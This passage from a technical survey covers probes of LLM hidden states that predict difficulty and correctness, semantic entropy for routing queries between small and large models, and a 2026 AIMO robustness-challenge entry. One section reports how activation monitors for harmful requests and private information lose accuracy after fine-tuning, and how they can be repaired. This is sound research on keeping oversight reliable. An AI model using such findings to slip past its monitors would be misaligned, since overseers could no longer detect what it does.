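The entropy of a model's output is sometimes a poor substitute for a difficulty probe. In *DiffAdapt*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) took 300 maths problems from each difficulty level of a large dataset, sampled ten solutions to each problem, and averaged the entropy of the next-token probabilities over each solution. For three models, average entropy was high both on the hardest problems, which they often got wrong, and on the easiest, which they usually got right. It was 22 to 25% lower on problems of intermediate difficulty. A rule that treats high entropy as a sign of difficulty would therefore send many of the easiest problems to a person or a stronger model.

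Liu and colleagues call the pattern on easy problems overthinking. It may also arise because an easy problem allows many correct wordings, which raises token entropy without making the answer uncertain. Semantic entropy is meant to remove this effect by grouping sampled answers by meaning. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that token-by-token difficulty readings from activations differed substantially from entropy.

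DiffAdapt uses correctness and entropy to sort its training problems into three classes, with thresholds that vary by model. For the DeepSeek-R1 models, a problem is "normal" if at least 85% of the sampled solutions are right and entropy is at most 0.35, "hard" if fewer than 60% are right, and "easy" otherwise. The names can mislead, because a problem that the model always solves with low entropy is normal, while one it solves seven times in ten is easy. Counting correct solutions requires an answer key, although Liu and colleagues describe the training problems as unlabelled.

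A two-layer network then learns to predict the class from the last layer's hidden state after the prompt. Each class has its own prompt, sampling temperature and token limit. Normal problems get the full limit and easy ones get 40% of it. Hard ones get 50%, since the model will probably fail on them anyway. Compared with treating every problem as normal, this saved 22.4% of tokens on Qwen3-4B and about 10% on two other models, with similar or better accuracy. On 40 olympiad problems, it cut the running time from 64 minutes to 10. That reduction is far larger than the average token saving, probably because the limits stop the few very long solutions that delay a batch.

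These gains come from the prompts and token limits as well as from the probe. Comparing the probe's choices with a random assignment of the same mix of settings can isolate its contribution. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) ran this control for a similar decision. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, and a probe of the prompt chose how many loops each question would get. On 50 held-out logic questions, the probe did not beat the 95th percentile of random assignments at any of 19 computing budgets, for either of two versions of the model. The test is small and the task differs from DiffAdapt's, but it shows that a good mix of settings can produce most of the benefit without identifying which questions are hard.

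### The effective dimension of a solution

Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, measure difficulty from the hidden states of the tokens the model writes, so their score is available only once the model has started answering. They record one layer's hidden state at every generated token, which gives a path through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They then compute the path's covariance matrix and sort its eigenvalues ν_1 ≥ ν_2 ≥ … ≥ ν_d, which measure how much the path varies along each of its main directions. The effective dimension is the smallest number of directions that account for a share ρ of the variation:

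d_ρ = min { k : (ν_1 + … + ν_k) / (ν_1 + … + ν_d) ≥ ρ }

If the eigenvalues are 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first three account for 90% of the total, so the effective dimension at ρ = 0.9 is 3. If all four are equal, it is 4. The researchers prove that equal eigenvalues always give the highest possible value.

They tested effective dimension on 86 problems from MATH500, half from the easiest of five difficulty levels and half from the hardest, with three Qwen2.5 models. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 0.94 for the 1.5-billion model and 0.96 for the 7-billion model. In the largest model, solutions to easy problems averaged an effective dimension of 155 at ρ = 0.95, compared with 285 for hard ones.

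Solution length may explain much of this. A path of n points can't vary in more than n − 1 directions, and hard problems usually need longer solutions. The measure worked almost as well on the first 20% of each solution, but 20% of a long solution is still longer than 20% of a short one, and the cutoff depends on the final length, which isn't known in advance. Comparing the measure with solution length alone would show how much the geometry adds. The problems also came only from the easiest and hardest levels, which are easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones.

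Masoomi and colleagues then predicted whether each solution would be correct, using features such as the path's average position and speed. From the first 20% of tokens, the AUROC was 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for the three models, in order of size. These figures are less impressive given how much the two groups of problems differ in difficulty. The largest model solved 96% of the easy problems and 48% of the hard ones. Based on the published success rates, a score that used only the problem's level would have an AUROC of about 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80, which is better than the geometric features for the middle model.

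### Comparing two answers to the same question

A score can predict correctness across questions without containing information about a particular answer. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and is right nine times, then answers a hard question ten times and is right once. A score of 0.9 for every answer to the easy question and 0.1 for every answer to the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90, even though right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

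A stricter test takes one right and one wrong answer to the same question and checks how often the right one has the higher score. Both answers share the question's topic, wording and difficulty, so these can't help tell them apart. Any score computed from the prompt alone is the same for both answers, so it gets 50%. This includes the probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues' starting value and DiffAdapt. To do better, a probe has to use some of the answer.

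Kirin applied both tests to Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times per token. The task was to judge whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given some facts and rules. The probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion in those 48 tokens.

On a first set of 599 questions, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the generated tokens. But two facts about the question, its length and the number of reasoning steps it required, gave 0.686. Kirin therefore generated a second set of 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. The baseline for this set combined token probabilities with six facts about the question.

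| Test on the second set | Baseline | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across questions (AUROC) | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |
| Within questions (right answer scored higher) | 52% | 74% | 69% |

Across questions, the baseline did as well as the hidden states. Combining them raised the AUROC by 0.053, but the 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero. The baseline's six facts included which option was correct, an advantage no deployed system would have. Kirin added this fact because the hidden states contained it too.

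When comparing answers to the same question, the probe scored 74%, while the baseline was close to chance. The probe's score comes from 73 pairs of answers to 43 questions, with an interval from 64% to 83%. A later check on all 237 available pairs gave 71%, with each answer scored by a probe that had not been trained on its question. The early hidden states therefore contain information about how a particular attempt will turn out, as well as how hard the question is.

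That information may also be in the text, because a simple classifier using the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs. Both methods seem to detect answers that will reach a conclusion too soon. The wrong answer stated its conclusion first in 78% of the 237 pairs. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of these pairs, but only 52% of the others.

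The result did not clearly extend beyond this model and task. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and in 57% of 102 pairs on another version of Ouro. Both intervals include 50%.

A probe that fails the stricter, within-question test can still help a system decide whether to send a question to a stronger model, because recognising hard questions is useful there however the probe does it. For that use, the probe should predict difficulty better than simpler descriptions of the question, such as its topic, length and wording. The within-question test matters when a system has to choose between several answers or stop a bad attempt early.

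### New topics and languages

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested probes trained on one maths dataset on another. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.720 on GSM8K, compared with 0.767 for one trained on GSM8K. Transfer from GSM8K to MATH was much worse for some models. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.540 on MATH, compared with 0.850 for one trained on MATH. MATH covers more subjects and a wider range of difficulty, which probably makes it the better training set.

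Larger changes of topic between training and testing reduce performance more. Zhu and colleagues' value function kept an AUROC of 0.89 when trained on ScienceQA and tested on MMBench, but its AUROC fell to 0.66 when it was trained on StrategyQA and tested on CommonsenseQA. A value function trained on CommonsenseQA itself had 0.81. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), probes of written reasoning that were trained on maths reached only 0.54 to 0.55 on science exam questions, while probes trained on those questions reached 0.63 to 0.69.

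A probe can also keep ranking inputs well by difficulty while its probabilities become wrong. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports this for probes trained on English problems and applied to other languages. The same predicted probability corresponded to different success rates in different languages, so a single cut-off would be too strict in some and too lenient in others. Spreading the same number of labelled examples over several languages made the scores more comparable.

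*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for omitting controls such as random subsets of the activations and classifiers that read only the text. Without these controls, a more elaborate probe's gain could come from its size or tuning.

### Closed models and model updates

Customers who use a model through a company's interface usually can't see its hidden states. They also can't use a probe trained on an open model instead. When Zhu and colleagues trained a value function on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.47 in one test and 0.50 in another, no better than chance. The two models' hidden states don't share coordinates, so weights fitted to one don't work on the other.

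A workable alternative is to run an open model on the same questions and train a probe on its hidden states to predict whether the closed model's answers were marked correct. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) gives some reason to expect this to work. In its tests on locating objects in images, a detector's score found a model's errors almost as well when computed from another model (AUROC 0.814) as when computed from the model itself (0.849). It cites similar results for probes on text tasks. Such a score mostly reflects difficulty that the models share. When the study held difficulty fixed and compared models, an ordinary linear probe dropped from second to eighth among twelve scores.

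Even with full access, a probe can stop working when the developer updates the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect safety-related properties of prompts, such as harmful requests and private information, and kept the probes fixed while the models changed. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and LoRA on a quantized model in 54%. The rate also depended on what the probe detected, ranging from 8% for unsafe requests that the model should refuse, to 57% for private information.

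How much fine-tuning degrades a probe also depends on the kind of probe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes on a model with 3 billion parameters lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC after fine-tuning. Probes that read each activation relative to a shared set of reference points, called anchors, lost much less. Their average loss on a model with 7 billion parameters was at most 1.2 points.

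Duan repaired the outdated probes without new labels by realigning the updated model's activations with the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information without erasing it.

Difficulty probes have a further problem that realignment can't solve, because a question that the old model got wrong may be easy for the updated one, whereas a harmful request is still harmful after an update. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained a small maths model with reinforcement learning. During training, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate, while the probe for difficulty based on models' performance became less accurate. After any update meant to improve the model's answers, engineers therefore need to mark a new sample of answers before they can trust the probe again.

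## A difficulty probe in the 2026 AIMO Interpretability Challenge

A model that answers a maths problem correctly may fail when someone rewords the problem. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, asked teams to predict such failures from the model itself. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, November 2026) describes an entry built on a difficulty probe. The team trained the probe without correctness or robustness labels, but needed some information about labels to turn its scores into predictions.

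### What counts as a robust answer

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers rewrite each problem. They rephrase it, rename its variables, move the same mathematics to a different setting, add irrelevant details or typing errors, or have an expert edit it without changing the answer. Another kind of rewrite makes the problem unsolvable, for example by adding a premise that contradicts the others, so the right response is to report that no solution exists.

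Let a_0 be a model's accuracy on the original problem and a_φ its accuracy on rewrites of kind φ. The label depends on the largest drop:

Δ = max_φ (a_0 − a_φ)

An answer is robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and spurious if it is at least 0.25. The organisers leave cases in between unlabelled and label only problems that the model always solves in their original form. Suppose a model solves 95% of the rephrased versions and all the renamed ones, but detects the contradictory premise only 30% of the time. Then Δ is 0.70 and the answer is spurious, because a large drop on one kind of rewrite is enough.

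The organisers published 71 labelled rows, each for one model on one of 36 problems. Of these, 34 were for four small models and 37 were for gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI. Teams could also see their entries' scores on two hidden validation sets, one with 14 cases for the Small Models Track and one with 21 for the Main Track.

In all 20 cases where two of the small models had labels on the same problem, the labels matched. Ishraq and colleagues therefore treated robustness as a property of the problem that a measure of difficulty might predict. However, when they labelled 96 problems themselves, only 37 had the same label for every model and setting, although these labels failed the team's own quality checks.

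### Learning how long a model will reason

Ishraq and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of one reference model's reasoning, using Qwen3.5-4B. They sampled two solutions from it for each of 497 competition problems, none of them among the organisers' 36. The target t for each problem was the logarithm of the number of tokens, averaged over the two samples, regardless of whether the solutions were correct.

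Reasoning length is a reasonable but rough guide to difficulty. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that output length separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended maths, compared with 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong answer had 1.3 to 4.8 times as much reasoning as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two groups overlapped too much for length alone to show whether a particular answer was wrong. Length is also only weakly related to how hard people find a problem. On visual puzzles, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 between models' reasoning length and human reaction time.

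To predict this length without generating a solution, the team ran each problem once through the model they wanted to score. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states over the prompt's tokens to get one list of numbers, h, and standardised each number. They then fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ_i (t_i − wᵀh_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error over the 497 problems, and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a layer with a few thousand numbers could fit all 497 targets exactly and still predict new ones badly. The difficulty score D is the average of the predictions from all layers. The rule predicts "robust" when D is at or below a threshold τ.

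In cross-validation, predicted and actual length had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 to 0.79 for each of the four small models. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported correlations above 0.8 for predicting models' own reasoning length from the question. The newer result shows that other models' hidden states also contain information about how long Qwen3.5-4B will reason.

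The target cannot separate the hardest problems from each other, because the team stopped each solution at 32,768 tokens. Both samples reached that limit on 141 of the 497 problems (28%). Doubling the limit reduced that share to 9% but did not improve predictions of robustness.

It is unclear whether the scored model uses the information that the probe reads. Sheng and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations by comparing hard questions with easy ones, and they lengthened or shortened the model's reasoning by adding or subtracting that direction. When Ishraq and colleagues pushed Qwen3.5-4B's activations along their probe's direction, the probe's readings at later layers changed but the length of the reasoning did not. They tried only one layer and one size of push.

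### Small margins on small samples

The table gives the number of correct predictions. The constant baseline gives the same answer for every problem a model solved, which is "robust" for Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and "spurious" for Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think. Familiarity measures how much probability the scored model assigns to the words of the problem. High familiarity can indicate that the problem was in the model's training data.

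| Method | Published rows, small models (34) | Hidden cases, Small Models Track (14) | Hidden cases, Main Track (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for each model | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Problem length | 24 | not reported | 12 |
| Familiarity, with a fixed threshold | not reported | 8 or 9 | 13 |
| Difficulty probe | 28 | 10 | 14 |

The hidden sets are far too small to establish that the probe is better. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that the usual error bars are too narrow on small test sets, and they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 45% to 88% for 10 correct out of 14, and from 45% to 83% for 14 out of 21. Both intervals include the accuracy of the constants and of coin-tossing.

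On the Main Track, the probe made a prediction for only 10 of the 21 cases. The other 11 involved gpt-oss-120b, which the team could not load in the competition's published software environment, so the entry gave a fixed answer for each of that model's three reasoning settings. The probe changed two predictions from what fixed answers would have given, and both changes were correct. If each change had a 50% chance of being correct, both would be correct a quarter of the time.

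The 34 published rows are better evidence, but several share a problem or differ only in one number, so they contain less information than 34 separate problems would. Ishraq and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole groups of related problems. The probe was 29 percentage points more accurate than the constants (interval 6 to 52) and 12 points more accurate than problem length (interval 2 to 26). However, they had used the same rows to decide that easier problems should count as more robust. A version that applied Qwen3.5-4B's probe to gpt-oss-120b's 37 rows got 26 right, compared with 25 for constants and 27 for problem length.

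Problem length may also be too weak a baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a hidden-state monitor with the simplest method that could plausibly explain its accuracy. Here that is probably a ridge regression on word frequencies. Ishraq and colleagues trained one to predict the same reasoning lengths, and it ranked the 34 rows with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the probe. It was clearly worse than the probe at predicting reasoning length on held-out problems, with a correlation of 0.60. The hidden states therefore contain more information about reasoning length than word frequencies do, but the labelled rows don't show that the extra information helps predict robustness.

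### A ranking that needed a batch

For part of the competition, familiarity looked like the better method. Until 15 October, the organisers' system passed all of a model's problems to an entry together, so the team could rank them by familiarity. On the published rows, answers to less familiar problems were more often robust, so the team labelled a set number of each model's least familiar problems robust. This got 12 of 14 hidden cases right on the Small Models Track and 15 of 21 on the Main Track.

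The organisers then began to pass one problem per call, so the method had no other problems to rank each one against. Suppose the rule is to label the least familiar 60% of a model's problems robust. With five problems, it labels three robust. With one problem, 60% rounds up to one, so the answer is always "robust". For a model with a share of one third, the number rounds down to zero, so the answer is always "spurious". The method had become equivalent to the constant baseline, and its scores fell to 9 of 14 and 12 of 21.

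A fixed familiarity threshold can also be applied to a single problem, but none of the three ways the team tried to set one got more than 9 of 14 right. The earlier 12 of 14 may have been partly luck, since a random ranking with the same number of "robust" answers for each model would get at least 12 right about 5% of the time.

Methods that use no labels can have the same dependence, though it is easy to miss. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) adds a model's stated confidence to the length of its reasoning, after rescaling both to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset. The paper calls the result zero-shot because it needs no gold labels. But a single new answer has no variance, so an engineer would have to use a fixed mean and variance from earlier answers.

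### Thresholds from the hidden labels

The difficulty probe scores one problem at a time, so it could still be used after the rules changed, but its thresholds came from the hidden set's labels. Ishraq and colleagues submitted an entry that predicted "spurious" for every case and scored 7 of 14. Another entry predicted "robust" for Qwen3.5-4B's cases and "spurious" for the rest, and scored 8. Changing the Qwen predictions to "robust" gains a point for each robust Qwen case and loses one for each spurious Qwen case, so the one-point increase shows that Qwen had one more robust case than spurious cases.

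Write r and q for a model's numbers of robust and spurious cases, n for their total and d for the change in score. Since r + q = n and r − q = d, the robust share is

π = r/n = (n + d) / (2n)

Qwen had five cases, so π = (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6, meaning three cases were robust and two were spurious. The team then set Qwen's threshold τ so that 60% of the organisers' 36 published problems had difficulty scores at or below it. This gave τ = 10.386, or about 32,400 tokens, just below the limit of 32,768. The rule therefore predicts "robust" for Qwen unless the probe predicts that the reasoning will come very close to the limit or reach it. Skywork had three cases and its score fell by one, so π was one third and the threshold was about 21,400 tokens.

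The team used the scores of its own entries to work out the number of cases for each model. Seventeen recorded scores were consistent with only one set of counts and two patterns of labels. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, warned that contest scores can leak labels in this way. In his smallest example, a single AUROC of 0.75 on four items reveals all four labels.

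The difficulty score uses the published labels only to set its direction. The final prediction needs no labels when it is made, but its threshold was set using a summary of the labels in the same set that produced the result of 10 out of 14. The constants used the same summary, so comparing 10 with 9 is fair, but neither figure shows how well the method would do where nobody can query the hidden labels.

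In the hidden set, one third of Skywork's cases and one third of Olmo's were robust, but in the published rows the shares were 67% and 78%. The constants' answer of "spurious" for these two models is therefore wrong for most of their published rows, which helps explain why the constants got only 18 of 34 right. Answering "robust" for every model would have got at least 24 right, and problem length got 24. The probe got 28 even though its thresholds were based on the hidden set's shares, so its ranking does seem to help on these rows. However, its lead over always answering "robust" is at most four rows, compared with ten over the original constants.

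### The relation reverses on MATH

Ishraq and colleagues also tested the probe on 137 labelled rows for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from the MATH dataset. The AUROC for treating easier problems as more robust was 0.88 on the competition rows but 0.35 on MATH. The interval on MATH was 0.25 to 0.45, entirely below chance, so easier problems there tended to be less robust. The relationship between familiarity and robustness also reversed.

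Their explanation is that different rewrites determine the labels in the two sets. On MATH, moving a problem to a different setting usually lowered the model's accuracy enough to make the answer spurious. 88% of the easiest problems had a rewrite of this kind, but only 45% of the hardest did. If such a rewrite made the answer spurious for 86% of the problems that had one, and nothing else had any effect, 76% of the easiest problems and 39% of the hardest would be spurious. Easy problems would then look more fragile only because more of them had been moved to a different setting.

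On the 39 MATH problems without this kind of rewrite, easier problems were again more robust. But the team chose this subset after seeing the reversal, and they call the result a plausible explanation rather than evidence that the probe transfers. The MATH rows also cover only one model and use an older labelling rule.

On competition problems, answers were most often spurious because of a contradictory premise, although that finding comes from only seven problems. In a separate test on competition problems with an added contradiction, Skywork pointed out the contradiction in none of 274 samples and gave the original answer in 44%. Qwen3.5-4B, tested on other problems, noticed contradictions in 23% of samples for the most familiar fifth of problems and 39% for the least familiar fifth, though differences in problem length may account for part of that gap. The competition labels therefore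 seem to measure largely whether a model checks a problem's premises. This is different from how hard the problem is, and the two may not be correlated elsewhere.

Reasoning length has a milder version of this problem when used to predict correctness. Althoubi found that the AUROC of length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight models tested when the questions came from benchmarks other than the main one. For most of the models, length transferred less well than any other signal.

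### Offline tests that picked the wrong method

Before submitting entries, Ishraq and colleagues compared candidate methods offline. The strongest, with an AUROC of 0.87, was a familiarity score based only on a problem's least probable tokens. It stayed highly significant (p = 0.001) after a correction for testing several candidates, but it got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right. The score averaged over all tokens had failed the offline test, but it got 10 right, then 12 after the team set the number of "robust" answers for each model. The familiarity scores they compared ranked in the opposite order offline and on the hidden set.

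The correction for multiple tests guards against lucky results on the offline data, but not against a different relation in the hidden set. Luck on the hidden set could also explain part of the reversal, since random guessing would get four or fewer of 14 cases right about 9% of the time. The team recommends validating a method on a different population from the one used to choose it, as their MATH test did for the probe.

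Choosing the best result can create an apparent signal even within one dataset. Štefánik and colleagues reported 58% accuracy for a baseline probe that used the best-performing layer. Ishraq and colleagues found that accuracy averaged 50.1% across layers and was 55.2% when the layer was chosen on separate data.

They list twenty rejected hypotheses, including agreement among a model's answers to reworded versions of a problem, which had an AUROC of 0.46 and required about 28,000 generated tokens per problem. But most of the tests could easily have missed a real effect. They had 33 to 61 labelled rows, and would have needed 63 to 320 for an 80% chance of detecting effects of the size they observed.

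## Disagreement among sampled answers as a signal for routing

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a different answer each time. If a question has one correct answer and ten samples give several different answers, at most one of those answers is right. Disagreement is therefore evidence of error, and measuring it requires no labels.

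This evidence can be used in a cascade, where a small model answers first and a larger one takes over only if that answer looks unreliable (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*). Researchers often call this routing, a term they also use when a probe is used to choose the model before any answer is generated.

### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word by word would overstate disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compare the answers' meanings instead.

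1. They sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which a language model or a smaller specialised model judges.
3. They compute the entropy of the groups' probabilities.

In the discrete version, a group's probability is its share of the samples, so the method works even when a model's developer reveals only its text. If n_c of the k samples fall into group c, the semantic entropy is

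H = −Σ_c (n_c / k) ln(n_c / k)

Dividing the entropy by ln k, where k is the number of sampled answers, gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a model is asked "In which year did the bridge open?" ten times and answers 1932 six times, 1930 three times and 1923 once. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, or 0.39 after dividing by ln 10.

| Group sizes among ten answers | Entropy (nats) | Divided by ln 10 |
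|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| ten different answers | 2.30 | 1 |

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so if the bridge opened in 1932 and all ten answers are 1930, the entropy is zero, the same as for ten correct answers.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and they note that it does not help with systematic errors. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.687 for a probe trained on labelled answers. They infer that confabulations made up a large share of these models' errors, though all the models in this comparison date from 2023.

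Semantic entropy does much worse when models repeat the same mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied it to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five samples per question. Its AUROC was 0.58, while probes of the models' activations reached 0.77 to 0.92.

Grouping can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others. The method put the two dates in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

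### Three targets for a routing signal

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used discrete semantic entropy to decide when a small model should hand a question to a large one. Their main test used Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters on 250 GSM8K problems. They sampled ten solutions from the small model, trimmed each to its final answer, grouped the answers, and took the largest group as the small model's answer. Without the trimming, correct answers that included different invented details had ended up in different groups.

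They scored entropy against three targets:

- **Small-model error:** the small model is wrong.
- **Useful escalation:** the small model is wrong and the large one is right.
- **Large-model success:** the large model is right.

| Difficulty | Small model | Large model | Small-model error | Useful escalation | Large-model success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | right | right | no | no | yes |
| Medium | wrong | right | yes | yes | yes |
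| High | wrong | wrong | yes | no | no |

Escalating a problem from a small model to a large one helps most at medium difficulty. The small model already gets easy problems right, and the large model also fails on the hardest ones. Ranking problems by a score that simply rises with difficulty therefore puts the hardest first, where escalation wastes the most money.

The table gives the AUROC for each target. Pishehvar and colleagues scored the last column against large-model failure, because high entropy should accompany failure. The step count is the number of calculation lines in GSM8K's reference solution.

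| Score | Small-model error | Useful escalation | Large-model failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Small model's average token probability | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.490 |
| Step count | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |

Entropy found the small model's errors well but was weaker at finding the errors that the large model would fix. The published accuracies help explain why. The small model was right on 37.2% of the problems, the large model fixed another 20.0%, and both failed on the remaining 42.8%. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.871 for small-model errors but ranks fixable and unfixable errors at random. Its AUROC for useful escalation would be

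(0.372 × 0.871 + 0.428 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.67

The measured 0.734 is higher, but the value was 0.682 with new samples for the same problems and 0.648 on a separate set of 150 problems. Entropy therefore seems to carry little information about which errors the large model would fix.

Routing by entropy still improved the cascade. Escalating the 56% of problems with the highest entropy gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random and 48.4% for using the large model on everything. The cascade could beat the large model because the small model was right on 8.8% of problems that the large one got wrong.

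The large model's accuracy of 48.4% is suspiciously low. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reports 90% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. Pishehvar and colleagues stopped every solution at 256 tokens, which may have cut many short. If so, entropy may partly detect unfinished solutions, since each can end on a different number. Keeping the small model's answers would also help less if the large model had room to finish.

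### Difficulty as a control

Pishehvar and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar result on arithmetic problems they had generated. They sampled answers to the same 96 problems in two separate runs, and entropy predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867. They first took this as a success, but then tried a rule that multiplies the number of digits by the number of operations, both of which a simple text search can read from the question. The rule scored 0.839 and 0.830. They treat differences below about 0.04 as noise, since resampling alone had moved entropy's AUROC by 0.037. Entropy therefore did no better than the rule, even though it required generating ten solutions and grouping them.

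They recommend reporting such a difficulty baseline next to any routing signal. How to interpret the comparison depends on where the difficulty measure comes from. In the arithmetic test, anyone can compute the measure for a new question, so a signal that only matches it isn't worth the extra computation. In GSM8K, the step count comes from the reference solution, and a system that had the solution would have no reason to route the question. The step count there shows how well a router would do if it somehow knew the question's difficulty.

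Semantic entropy beat this reference at predicting small-model errors by 0.222 on the first GSM8K sample and 0.242 on the second, so it must distinguish between problems that take the same number of steps.

Pishehvar and colleagues describe the reference as an upper bound, but it applies only to methods that rely on the number of steps. A better estimate of difficulty could narrow the gap. Lugoloobi and colleagues' pre-answer probes reached about 0.77 on GSM8K for two other models, but Pishehvar and colleagues did not test a probe on that dataset.

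Raw difficulty is too weak a baseline for predicting useful escalation, because it cannot represent a peak at medium difficulty. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore add a calibrated baseline. For each problem, it calculates how often escalation helped on at least eight other problems of the same or nearly the same difficulty, which requires labels for those problems. On GSM8K the calibrated baseline scored 0.499, no better than raw difficulty, so they suggest computing both baselines and comparing the signal with whichever scores higher.

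They also check how much a perfect router could gain. On the arithmetic problems, the large model was right 65.6% of the time, and choosing perfectly between the two models would have raised that to 67.7%, so no signal could have added more than 2.1 points. A router could still have matched the large model's accuracy for less money. Escalating a question is of little use when neither model has learned the relevant facts, and in a preliminary test on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things, both models were wrong on 72% of questions.

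### What the samples cost

The small model has to generate all its samples before the system can decide anything, even for questions that it ends up keeping. Let one answer from the small model cost 1 and one from the large model cost γ. With k samples per question and a share r of questions escalated, the average costs per question are

cascade: k + rγ

large model for everything: γ

The cascade is cheaper when k + rγ < γ, so k must be less than (1 − r)γ. Dividing by 1 − r gives

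γ > k / (1 − r)

If a system samples the small model ten times per question and escalates 10% of questions, it costs less than sending everything to the large model only when a large-model call costs more than 11.1 small-model calls. If it escalates 56%, the threshold rises to 22.7. Pishehvar and colleagues' large model has about 12 times as many parameters as the small one. If a large-model call also costs 12 times as much, their cascade costs the equivalent of 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 small-model calls per question, 39% more than sending everything to the large model.

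Using fewer samples solves most of this problem. The AUROC for small-model errors was 0.862 with ten samples in a repeat run, 0.865 with five and 0.791 with three. The table shows some of the resulting cascades. The combined signal adds the small model's average token probability to the entropy.

| Samples | Signal | Share escalated | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | large model for everything | 100% | 12.0 | 48.4% |
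| 3 | combined | 70% | 11.4 | 50.0% |
| 5 | combined | 40% | 9.8 | 50.8% |
| 5 | entropy | 55% | 11.6 | 52.0% |
| 10 | entropy | 55% | 16.6 | 51.2% |

With five samples, the cascade was cheaper and more accurate than the large model. But the savings were modest, and the researchers chose these settings using results on the same 250 problems. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to cost, which depends on the hardware and how many requests it processes at once.

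### Looking up similar questions

Pishehvar and colleagues also tried to avoid sampling. They ran both models on a set of questions in advance and stored the graded results. For a new question, the system finds the stored questions with the most similar text embeddings and takes a weighted vote of their outcomes. This predicted large-model success with an AUROC of 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic, but 0.518, close to chance, on GSM8K.

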